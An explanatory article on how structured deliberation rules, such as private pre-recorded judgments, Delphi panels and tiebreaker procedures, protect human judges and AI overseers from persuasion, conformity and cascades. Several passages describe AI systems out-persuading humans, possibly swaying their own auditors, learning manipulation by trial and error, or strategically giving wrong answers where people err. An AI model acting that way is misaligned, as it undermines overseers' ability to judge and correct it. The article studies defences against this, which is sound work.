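# Structured deliberation rules as protection against persuasion and groupthink

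## How a judge can be swayed, and how protection is measured

Structured deliberation rules are procedures people adopt before judging a question, to control what they see, in what order, and how they record and combine their opinions. Some are simple, such as writing down a private answer before anyone speaks. Others take weeks, as when a panel of anonymous experts revises its forecasts over several rounds. Most come from psychology, forecasting, intelligence analysis and political science, and were designed for human groups.

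AI gives these rules a new use. People increasingly judge output that they cannot fully check, such as a long program, a proof, or a summary of documents that nobody has time to read. The system that produced the work can also argue for it and answer objections. An overseer, the person whose judgment decides whether an AI system's output is accepted, rewarded or corrected, is then a little like a juror who hears from only one lawyer. An overseer is one kind of judge, which here means any person or model that must decide a question after hearing arguments. The persuader is the person or AI system that argues for an answer and gains if the judge accepts it. A protocol is the fixed set of rules for what the persuader and judge exchange and what the judge does with it.

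### How persuasive AI systems already are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. Randomly recruited members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control chat did. On the same measure, professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite competitive debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13.

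The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their scores rose by one point, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for that charity increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3%.

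The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it matched the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all conditions, persuasive effect correlated closely with the number of such claims, and less closely with the number of accurate ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and identifies factual richness as a stronger influence on persuasion than personalisation or model scale, though findings on personalisation conflict.

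Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This fading is of little help to an overseer who must approve or reject something the same day.

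Policy proposals have no answer key, so the 13-point shift shows that people changed their views, but not whether their judgment got worse. The participants were also ordinary survey-takers with no protocol to follow. The researchers raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

### Five routes of undue influence

Undue influence is a change of judgment caused by something other than the merits of the case. It can reach a judge by at least five routes:

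- The source: a reviewer passes a weak safety analysis because it carries the name of a famous laboratory.
- The order of exposure: a programmer reads the AI system's diagnosis of a bug before looking at the code, and afterwards looks only where the diagnosis points.
- Social pressure: three colleagues have approved a design, and the fourth keeps her doubts to herself.
- Shifting criteria: an examiner sets out to grade a proof on correctness and ends up rewarding it for clarity, after its author has dwelt on how clear it is.
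- One-sided selection of evidence: a persuader describes the three tests a system passed and leaves out the two it failed, so that every sentence is true.

The last of these fits the findings on volume well, because thirty-seven claims can all be accurate and still support only one side.

These routes are hard to close because each is partly legitimate. A laboratory's name carries some information if the laboratory has a good record, and so does the agreement of three competent colleagues. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes normative influence, which is pressure to meet other people's expectations, from informational influence, which is the acceptance of what others say "as evidence about reality". Someone who goes along with a group to avoid ridicule is under normative influence, while someone who does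 so because they think four people probably see better than one is under informational influence.

Their experiment shows both at work. Students had to say which of three lines matched a given line, an easy task borrowed from Solomon Asch. Each student completed two series of 18 trials. In 12 trials of each series, the other apparent participants all gave the same wrong answer, making 24 such trials in total. Students who sat face to face with three confederates of the experimenter gave that wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw the supposed answers of the rest as lights on a panel. They erred 5.92 times on average. Another set of students had the same partitions and lights, but were also promised theatre tickets if their group was among the five that made the fewest mistakes. They erred 12.47 times on average.

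Accuracy fell sharply even though the tickets rewarded it. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the difference to normative influence, because the lights gave both sets of students behind partitions the same information. Seven of the fifteen students in the ticket condition also mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others. Some of the errors that remained without face-to-face contact probably reflect informational influence, but they are harder to interpret because some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. The exact figures deserve little weight, since each condition had only 13 to 15 people. In all three conditions, students made more errors when they had to judge the lines from memory, which fits Deutsch and Gerard's expectation that uncertain people are easier to sway. This is relevant to overseers of hard-to-check work, who are uncertain most of the time.

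The distinction affects the choice of remedy. According to the OpenTextBC textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, meaning that the person comes to believe the claim. Anonymity can help people voice doubts they still have, but it helps much less once those doubts are gone. A lone overseer talking to an AI system probably faces mostly informational influence, while a panel of overseers faces both kinds.

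### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how groups go wrong. In 1971 he introduced the term groupthink for premature agreement in a cohesive group whose members don't voice their doubts. He worked from historical cases, comparing the Bay of Pigs invasion, the unpreparedness at Pearl Harbor and the escalations in Korea and Vietnam with two decisions he thought were made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In his theory, groupthink is most likely when a close-knit group is under stress, is cut off from outside experts, has no methodical way of deciding and has a leader who pushes a preferred answer. Members then censor themselves, pressure dissenters and mistake silence for consent, and the group considers few options and neglects the risks of the one it prefers.

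Groupthink theory became famous long before researchers had tested much of it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Case studies and experiments rarely found the full pattern, and few experiments found the worse decisions that made groupthink a concern. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

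Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the same literature condition by condition, including eleven laboratory studies. Cohesion, which Janis had considered the most important cause, was poorly supported. Some experiments found no effect, and others found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. The evidence on leadership was stronger, with groups under directive leaders generally bringing up fewer facts and considering fewer solutions. There was also some support for poor decision procedures as a cause. In one case, the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions but showed none of the symptoms of groupthink, and the researchers who studied it credited its methodical procedure.

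The two reviews differ on what individual experiments showed. Turner and Pratkanis list a 1984 study by Callaway and Esser among those with no sign of impaired decisions. Esser, a co-author of that study, reports that the first analysis found no effect, but that a second one, which regrouped the teams by how cohesive their members said they felt, found the worst decisions in highly cohesive teams without a procedure. A result that appears only after regrouping is weak evidence, and Esser thought it too early to judge the theory. The evidence supports a more modest claim than the popular idea, which is that how a group is led and how it makes decisions seem to matter more than how close its members are. That claim is more useful here because rules can change leadership and procedure. However, most of the experiments measured how much people said and how freely they disagreed, which doesn't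 show that they got the answer right.

### Judgment under unusual inputs

Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, questions whether the judge's own standards are sound, a separate concern from how information reaches the judge. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and fail worse on adversarial examples, which are inputs found by deliberately searching for ones that cause errors. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of the same weakness. People formed their moral reactions in a narrow range of situations, and an AI system could put them in situations well outside that range.

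This can happen even when the AI system isn't hostile. Suppose a person asks a well-meaning assistant to help them work out what they most want, over months of reflection. In looking for whatever the person will endorse most strongly, the assistant may in effect be searching for adversarial examples, and it could come up with moral arguments that are, in Wei Dai's phrase, "wrong but extremely persuasive". In this case, long reflection gives the error more time to influence the person, even though people usually propose it as the cure for hasty judgment.

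Deliberate manipulation is a second danger, and Wei Dai thinks it is easier to carry out than to defend against. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted the intended values, so an AI system can learn to manipulate by trial and error. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the manipulation but would also severely hinder the person's own moral development.

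This is an argument from analogy, and no experiment has tested it directly. The persuasion experiments give it some support, because people failed to notice false claims, and the argument depends on that kind of weakness. But most of the change disappeared within months, which does not look like a lasting corruption of anyone's values. Even so, one or a few short chats are a poor stand-in for years of daily advice.

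### Accuracy when the persuader is right and when it is wrong

When questions have known answers, an experimenter can partly distinguish useful advice from manipulation. The persuader argues sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for a wrong one, and the experimenter records the judge's accuracy separately in each case. Useful advice should raise accuracy in the first case, while manipulation shows up as lower accuracy in the second.

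One figure is not enough to measure protection, because advice can help or mislead a judge. In an invented example, a judge who is right 60% of the time unaided is right 85% of the time with good advice and 35% of the time with bad advice.

| | Persuader is right | Persuader is wrong | Average if half the advice is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ignores all advice | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge hears advice with no protocol | 85% | 35% | 60% |
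| Judge follows a useful protocol | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |

The judge who ignores everything is perfectly resistant but gains nothing on average, because ignoring bad advice gains 25 points and ignoring good advice loses 25. A study that measured only how far a persuader moved people would rate this judge a complete success. The useful protocol loses 5 points when the persuader is right and gains 20 when the persuader is wrong.

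The value of that trade depends on how often the advice is good. If the persuader is right in a share *p* of cases, average accuracy is *p* times the first figure plus (1 − *p*) times the second. With the figures above, the protocol beats both alternatives when *p* is between 20% and 80%. At 90%, the judge would do better with no protocol (80% against 77.5%), and at 10%, the judge would do better ignoring the advice (60% against 57.5%). An overseer rarely knows *p*, and a persuader that can choose when to mislead will do so in the cases where it gains the most from it. Where one wrong approval could do great harm, the second figure therefore deserves more weight than it gets in a plain average.

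Both figures need an answer key. Experimenters get one by choosing questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Tests of AI debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and of consultancy, in which an AI system argues only one side, use the same method. The moral questions that worry Wei Dai have no agreed answer key.

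## Recording a private judgment before discussion

Under this rule, each judge studies the evidence alone, then writes down an answer, their confidence in it, and their reasons. They do this before seeing anyone else's view, whether a colleague's or an AI system's. They may change their answer afterward, but they record the new one separately, so the group keeps both and can decide which to count.

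*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that software hide a language model's output until the accountant using it has entered a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. Recording the conclusion makes any later change visible, and the confidence figure distinguishes a guess from a firm view. The written evidence preserves facts that only one person may have noticed.

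### Writing an answer down before hearing the group

Conformity means moving towards the majority's view because it is the majority's view, and Asch's original line experiments are its best-known demonstration. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955), Asch reported that students who heard a unanimous group name the wrong line went along with it in 36.8% of their answers. People working alone almost never get these lines wrong. The students had no earlier answer of their own to stand by. They had to answer aloud, and Asch points out in his 1956 monograph that their turn always came directly after the others had given the wrong answer.

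Deutsch and Gerard ran extra versions of their experiment in which students wrote down each judgment before learning the others' answers. Some wrote on a sheet that they didn't sign and later threw away. Others signed the sheet and knew the experimenter would collect it. A third group, all behind partitions, wrote on a Magic Pad, a toy slate that they wiped clean after every trial so nobody else could see what they had written. The table shows the average number of times, out of 24, that students repeated the majority's wrong answer.

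| | Nothing written | Magic Pad | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | – | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 | 3.90 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

Writing on an unsigned sheet cut these errors by about three-quarters in both settings. It worked at least as well as writing on a signed one, although Deutsch and Gerard had expected a commitment to other people to have a stronger effect than a commitment to oneself. They suspected that students thought others might read anything they wrote in ink. The Magic Pad removed that possibility and cut errors by only about a third. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from feeling answerable for one's own view, which is the same normative pressure that otherwise leads people to agree with the group. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that a group can use this pressure to demand independence from its members.

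Their results also suggest that students who gave in early were more likely to give in again. Students who began with the harder memory trials averaged 5.71 errors over the whole session, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view.

These figures are also rough because the groups were small, but a more serious limit is that the students' first answers were nearly always right. Writing them down protected correct answers from a wrong majority. The experiment could not show how commitment affects someone who starts out wrong and then faces a correct majority.

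### How a cascade forms

Judges can mislead one another even when nobody feels any pressure. In a cascade, judges speak in turn and follow the earlier answers instead of their own evidence. Suppose a panel must say whether a program is safe, and each judge has an independent private clue that is right with probability 2/3. Each judge combines their own clue with what the earlier answers reveal and picks the side with more support. If the sides tie, they follow their own clue.

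1. The first judge follows their own clue.
2. The second judge repeats that answer if their clue agrees with it. If it disagrees, the count is one against one and their own clue decides. Either way, the others can tell what the clue was.
3. If the first two answers match, the third judge knows of two clues on one side and can have at most one on the other. They follow the first two whatever their own clue is, so their answer tells the fourth judge nothing new. The fourth judge is in the same position, and so is everyone after that.
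4. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out and the third judge starts afresh.

The first two judges are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree and the process starts again. A cascade is therefore wrong with probability (1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9), or one in five.

If the judges write down their answers before anyone speaks, the panel can count every clue. The majority on a nine-judge panel is then wrong only if at least five clues mislead, which happens about 14.5% of the time.

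| Judges | Majority wrong, answers written privately | Majority wrong, judges speak in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 9 | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| 25 | 4.2% | 20.0% |

Following the cascade is reasonable for each judge, since a follower is wrong about 20% of the time and would be wrong 33% of the time by trusting their own clue. But followers contribute no evidence, so 25 judges speaking in turn do hardly better than nine. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) surveys three decades of this theory. It describes a cascade as a complete blockage of learning and discusses how fragile mass behaviour can be. In the example, the agreement of 25 people may rest on two clues, so a little new public evidence could overturn it.

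Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades in a laboratory. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and a second urn held the reverse. After one urn was chosen, each student privately saw a ball from it and then, in turn, announced a guess about which urn it was. Correct guesses earned cash. In most of the rounds where the early announcements clearly favored one urn, later students followed them regardless of their own ball. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated such experiments and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports, which also produced substantial cascades. A company that grades its reviewers on how often they agree with colleagues creates a similar incentive.

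The 14.5% figure depends on the clues being independent, which private writing cannot ensure. Suppose nine overseers read the same misleading argument from an AI system, and it leaves each of them with a 60% chance of being wrong. A majority of the nine will then be wrong about 73% of the time, and adding more overseers raises that figure. Writing answers privately stops overseers from passing errors to each other, but it doesn't correct an error they all picked up from the same source.

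### When comparing answers improves them

Research on numerical estimates complicates the case for keeping judges from learning each other's views. If only independence mattered, the best panel would be a statistical group, meaning people who never interact and whose separate judgments are averaged or counted.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked people factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in a given year, and let them revise their estimates after seeing those of others. According to Girard, Pavlov and Wilson's *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (2016), Lorenz's team reported that estimates became less diverse and people more confident, while overall accuracy fell. Girard's team adds that other researchers criticised this interpretation, and that a similar study with different statistical tests found that groups made better decisions with more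 feedback.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had people revise their estimates in two kinds of network. The group's average estimate improved when everyone had the same number of neighbours. When one central person was visible to everyone else, the average drifted towards that person's estimate, and so improved or worsened depending on how good that estimate was.

An invented example shows how both results are possible. Three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100 and answer 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, so the group is off by 10.

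- If all three move halfway to the average, the answers become 90, 105 and 135. Diversity has halved, but the average is still 110.
- If the person who said 100 stays put and the other two move, the answers are 90, 100 and 135. The average improves to about 108.
- If the person who said 160 is the centre of the network and the others move halfway towards them, the answers are 115, 130 and 160. The average is now 135.

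A loss of diversity therefore does not by itself make a group less accurate. The result depends on who changes their estimate and whose estimate they move towards. Becker and his co-authors found that people whose first estimates were accurate tended to revise them less, which moved the average closer to the truth. That pattern could fail if everybody sees the estimate of someone who is confident but wrong, as could happen when a single AI system advises a whole panel.

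Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers, and finally gave revised individual answers. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first answers. Within each group, people could exchange reasons and notice when someone knew more than the others. The groups didn't hear each other, so their answers kept some independence, and a mistake in one group could not spread through the room as it could have in a single large discussion.

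All of these questions asked for numbers, and averaging can cancel out errors in opposite directions, but that doesn't help a judge who must accept or reject an answer. Girard and colleagues tested choices between two answers, with 52 students, five questions and ten rounds per question. After each round, students saw only anonymous counts of what others had chosen. A correct answer paid 10 tokens, a wrong one paid nothing, and "I am not sure" paid 6, so naming an answer was worthwhile only for students who were at least 60% sure of it.

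Students influenced one another substantially, even on logic puzzles they could have solved alone. Of those who began with the right answer, about 90% were right in later rounds. Those who began unsure were right about half the time by the end, and those who began with a wrong answer only about a quarter of the time. Groups did worst on tricky questions, where a wrong answer looks obviously correct to many people. The students sorted themselves into the confident and the unsure, so the figures don't prove that admitting doubt causes learning. But they are a reason to ask for a confidence level along with the first answer, since a form that accepts only "yes" or "no" records a guess as if it were a firm view.

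### Facts that only one member knows

Careful private judgment is sometimes not enough, because no single judge has all the facts. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to release a program. All three know the same two facts in its favour, and each knows one fact against it that the others don't. If every fact carries equal weight, each reviewer sees two reasons to approve and one to reject. All three therefore privately vote to approve, even though together they know two facts for release and three against.

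In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts needed to find the best answer are scattered among the group's members. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the method with groups choosing between candidates for student president. They found that discussion often failed to bring out the scattered facts, and groups instead spent their time on what everyone already knew. A meta-analysis of 65 hidden profile studies (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups whose members all had full information.

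A fact that three members know is more likely to come up than one that only a single member knows, because any of the three can mention it. Members may also repeat information that supports the choice they arrived with. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned the others' preferences at the outset paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions as a result.

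The rule therefore works best as a way of collecting evidence, with the panel circulating the written reasons before it reveals the votes. In the example, the reviewers would then see all three objections before anyone knew there was a majority. If the panel instead opened by reading out the private votes, as many committees do, the reviewers would discover that they all agreed and might stop there.

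### Judging before or after seeing an AI system's answer

An AI system's advice can act as an anchor, a first piece of information from which people adjust too little. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether judging before seeing the advice prevents this. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which contradicted the testimony in the third case. Half of the participants judged before they saw that rating. The other half had to confirm or modify it before giving their own judgment.

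On the case where the AI rating was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, against 36.8% of those who had already seen the rating. The first group then saw the wrong rating too and had to confirm or modify it, and their accuracy dropped to 43.2%. At the equivalent step, 34.2% of the other group were right, and the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

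Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong rating, while 32 kept to the testimony and 32 settled on "medium". The bad advice had mostly turned correct judgments into undecided ones. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. Those who judged first were again closer to the testimony beforehand, but after seeing the wrong ratings, only 31.3% of them got all three affected cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

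In the first experiment, seeing the AI rating early helped when the rating was right. Of those who saw the rating first, 63.2% were right on both such cases, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. This advantage disappeared in the larger experiment.

Agudo and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which judging first worked better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw it first. Green and Chen (2019) had people predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and they were most accurate when they gave one estimate before seeing the algorithm's assessment and another after it. It is therefore uncertain whether judging first improves the final decision. It more clearly protects the first answer, because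 people give that answer before they see the advice.

One response is to count the first answer toward the final decision. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

If people are right 70% of the time, an AI system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the person and the system are both right in 56% of cases. Only the person is right in 14% of cases, and the tiebreaker agrees with them 70% of the time, which adds 9.8 percentage points. Only the system is right in another 24%, and the tiebreaker agrees with it at the same rate, which adds 16.8 points. The procedure is therefore right 82.6% of the time, more often than either the person or the system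 alone.

Berger and colleagues recombined more than 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. The procedure was more accurate than people given ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the accuracy differences stayed the same, ordinary advice would be more accurate when the AI was right less than about 53% of the time.

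The loss arose because the errors were not independent. When the AI and the first person disagreed and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer in only 47% of cases, which suggests that people and machines often get the same cases wrong. The procedure also needs competent people. In a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews and did barely better than chance, some forms of AI advice with explanations did better than using a tiebreaker. None of the AI systems was trying to get its own answer adopted. The procedure keeps an AI's arguments away from both people but still counts its answer as a vote, so a system that knows where people tend to err could give wrong answers in those cases.

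Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a database. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It was to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 through its Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The article doesn't require either person to compare the images before learning that the system has found a match.

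### When the first answer blocks a deserved correction

Recording a person's first answer makes it possible to see how advice affected their judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the person and the AI system disagree and one of them is right. A person who was right can keep their answer or wrongly give it up, and a person who was wrong can accept the AI's correction or wrongly refuse it. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

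In Berger and colleagues' data, the most common failure was rejecting correct advice. People who disagreed with the AI mostly kept their own answers whether or not it was right. They adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. The tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend and hadn't seen the AI's answer, agreed with a correct AI in 71% of cases. People who make up their minds before hearing advice have an opinion to defend, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing that opinion down, because people can also defend one they never recorded.

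Confidence strengthens the effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 trials in which 27 people first gave an answer that differed from the AI's. They then adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% of the time when it was at the highest. The link remained after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, but the result fits what Girard and colleagues saw among students who began confident and wrong.

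Something similar happens when the first impression comes from other people. In *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers read an AI summary of product reviews either before or after the reviews. The summary influenced them most when it came first and was negative. When it came after the reviews, it often didn't change their opinions. Which order is better depends on whether the reviews or the summary is more accurate.

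*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether its rule reduces harmful reliance on AI or fixes people in their first mistake. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote their answers on a Magic Pad, and could erase them, held to them less firmly than students who wrote on paper. This suggests that an overseer could soften the commitment by recording a first answer that no colleague or superior will see with a name attached, and stating at the time what evidence would change it. But the students only had to resist a wrong majority, so the results cannot show whether a softer commitment would make people more open to good advice than to bad.

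## The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, each expert on a panel first fills in a questionnaire separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, so the experts can't tell who gave which answer. The experts answer again, and after two or three rounds the facilitator averages the final answers. The experts don't have to meet or know who else is taking part.

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force. RAND traced it to the late 1940s in a later evaluation, but it took its familiar form in the 1950s. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) dates the use of repeated rounds with controlled feedback to his work with Olaf Helmer in 1953. He argued that the person who talks most tends to sway a committee, although how much people talk has little to do with what they know. He also objected that much of the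 discussion serves the interests of members or of the group without helping to solve the problem, and that members feel pressure to conform, as Asch's line experiments had shown.

Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), list four features that define a Delphi procedure:

- Anonymity: panelists answer in private and don't learn who gave which answer, so rank and a forceful manner count for less.
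- Iteration: panelists answer the same question more than once, and can change their minds without losing face.
- Controlled feedback: panelists hear from each other only through the facilitator, who passes on a summary of the estimates and sometimes the reasons for them.
- Statistical aggregation: the group's answer is the mean or median of the final estimates, so nobody has to give in for the panel to finish.

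Dalkey gives a simple argument for the median. If the true value lies above the median, at least half the panelists gave the median or something lower, and none of them can be closer to the truth than the median. The same holds in reverse if the true value lies below. The median is therefore always at least as close to the truth as half the panel. This guarantee is weak, because if every estimate is far too low, the median will be too.

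### A three-round exercise

In this invented example, a company asks five reviewers what share of the programs written by its AI coding tool contain a serious security flaw. A full audit later puts the figure at 14%.

| Panelist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Ben | 6% | 10% | 11% |
| Chloe | 8% | 12% | 13% |
| Dev | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| Eva | 25% | 22% | 17% |
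| Median | 8% | 12% | 13% |

1. After the first round, the facilitator reports a median of 8% and a middle half running from 6% to 10%. Ana and Eva fall outside that range, so the facilitator asks them for reasons. Ana once found flaws in two programs out of 50, using the company's standard tests. Eva points out that those tests skip the code that handles passwords, and that a quarter of the programs in her last audit had flaws there.
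2. In the second round, Ana realises that her tests could not have found such flaws, and triples her estimate. Ben, Chloe and Dev also move up, while Eva comes down slightly. The middle half now runs from 12% to 15%, which leaves Ben and Eva outside it. Ben writes that many of the programs don't handle passwords at all.
3. In the third round, Eva accepts Ben's point and comes down to 17%. The answers have mostly settled, and the facilitator reports the median of 13%.

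The panel started 6 points from the truth and finished 1 point from it. Suppose the facilitator had passed on only the median and the range. Eva would have seen that she was far from everybody else, but the others would not have learned why. The second-round answers might then have been 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 15%. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates would have shrunk from 21 points to 9, making the panel look more certain, but the median would still have been 8%, no closer to the truth.

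The original method begins with an open round in which panelists say which issues matter. The facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire for the later rounds. Most modern versions skip the open round and begin with fixed questions.

### How Delphi compares with other methods

In 1968 RAND ran ten experiments with university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 general-knowledge questions. Dalkey reports that, more often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

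Rowe and Wright reviewed the later evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups beat statistical groups, whose members never interact, in 12 studies and lost in two, with two ties. They beat interacting groups, whose members discuss freely and then give a joint judgment, in five studies and lost in one, with two ties. The abstract of the 2001 chapter lists only one tie in the second comparison, apparently by mistake, since the chapter itself reports two, in experiments by Fischer (1981) and Sniezek (1990). The chapter also describes another study in which Delphi did better on general-knowledge questions and worse on forecasts.

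The count of 12 studies to 2 overstates the support for Delphi. Only five of the 12 found clear gains in accuracy, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or did better by too little to rule out chance. The remaining two found gains only under certain conditions. In one, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field, but less accurate on questions outside it. In one of the two studies that went against Delphi, the panel's average answer to seven of the eight questions became less accurate after feedback.

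Some of Delphi's benefit may not come from feedback. Rowe and Wright describe studies in which control groups answered the same questions again without feedback. Groups that received feedback did no better than these control groups, or did worse. In Sniezek's *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), working groups forecast sales, and some of the largest improvements appeared in the first Delphi round, before any feedback. Rowe and Wright suggest that people may think harder about a first answer when they expect others to see it. If so, a panel could get part of Delphi's benefit from the private first answer alone.

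Delphi has shown no consistent advantage over other structured methods. The most similar method is the nominal group technique, in which members write down estimates, discuss them, and then make final estimates in private. Some studies found this technique more accurate, one found Delphi more accurate, and others found no notable difference. Graefe's *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* reports a laboratory test in which 227 people estimated ten percentages. The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi matched ordinary meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, while prediction markets, in which people bet on the answer, did worse than meetings on three. The task did not involve facts scattered among the members, so a structured exchange had little information to bring out.

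Many of these experiments tested a much simpler version of the method RAND designed. The panelists were usually students, the questions often came from almanacs, and the feedback was often just a mean or a median. A student who has no idea how wide Jupiter is may sensibly move towards the average guess, but the other students know no more. Rowe and Wright argue that such versions represent Delphi poorly. This doesn't show that the full method would outperform meetings, because the experiments simplified the meetings too. Colleagues who care about the outcome and know each other's strengths might do better in a real meeting than strangers do in a laboratory.

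Studies of the method also need many participants, because each panel yields only one group result. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, calculate that a sound comparison of panels of five with panels of nine would need 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. The two earlier studies of panel size had at most a handful of groups of each size. Rowe and Wright's advice to use between five and 20 experts therefore rests on little direct evidence. There is also little direct evidence on how many rounds to use. One study found that accuracy rose up to the third round and then fell, and another found that quality rose up to the fourth.

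### Reasons and averages as feedback

*The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 1996) compared three kinds of second round, which differed in what the facilitator passed on to panelists. Some panelists received the group's means and medians, some received other panelists' reasons but no averages, and some answered again without feedback.

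Accuracy improved most among the panelists who received reasons. They were less inclined to change their forecasts than the other two groups, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. The other groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their forecasts. A facilitator who judged feedback by how much opinion moved, or by how quickly the panel agreed, would therefore have picked the wrong kind.

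Rowe and Wright explain the result with Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between normative and informational influence. In their account, an average changes people's answers more because it mostly exerts social pressure, while reasons shift answers in a better direction by giving people information. This can be only part of the explanation, because panelists who received no feedback also changed their answers more than those who received reasons, and they faced no pressure from a majority. Perhaps reading other people's arguments also made panelists reconsider their own and discouraged them from swapping one guess for another.

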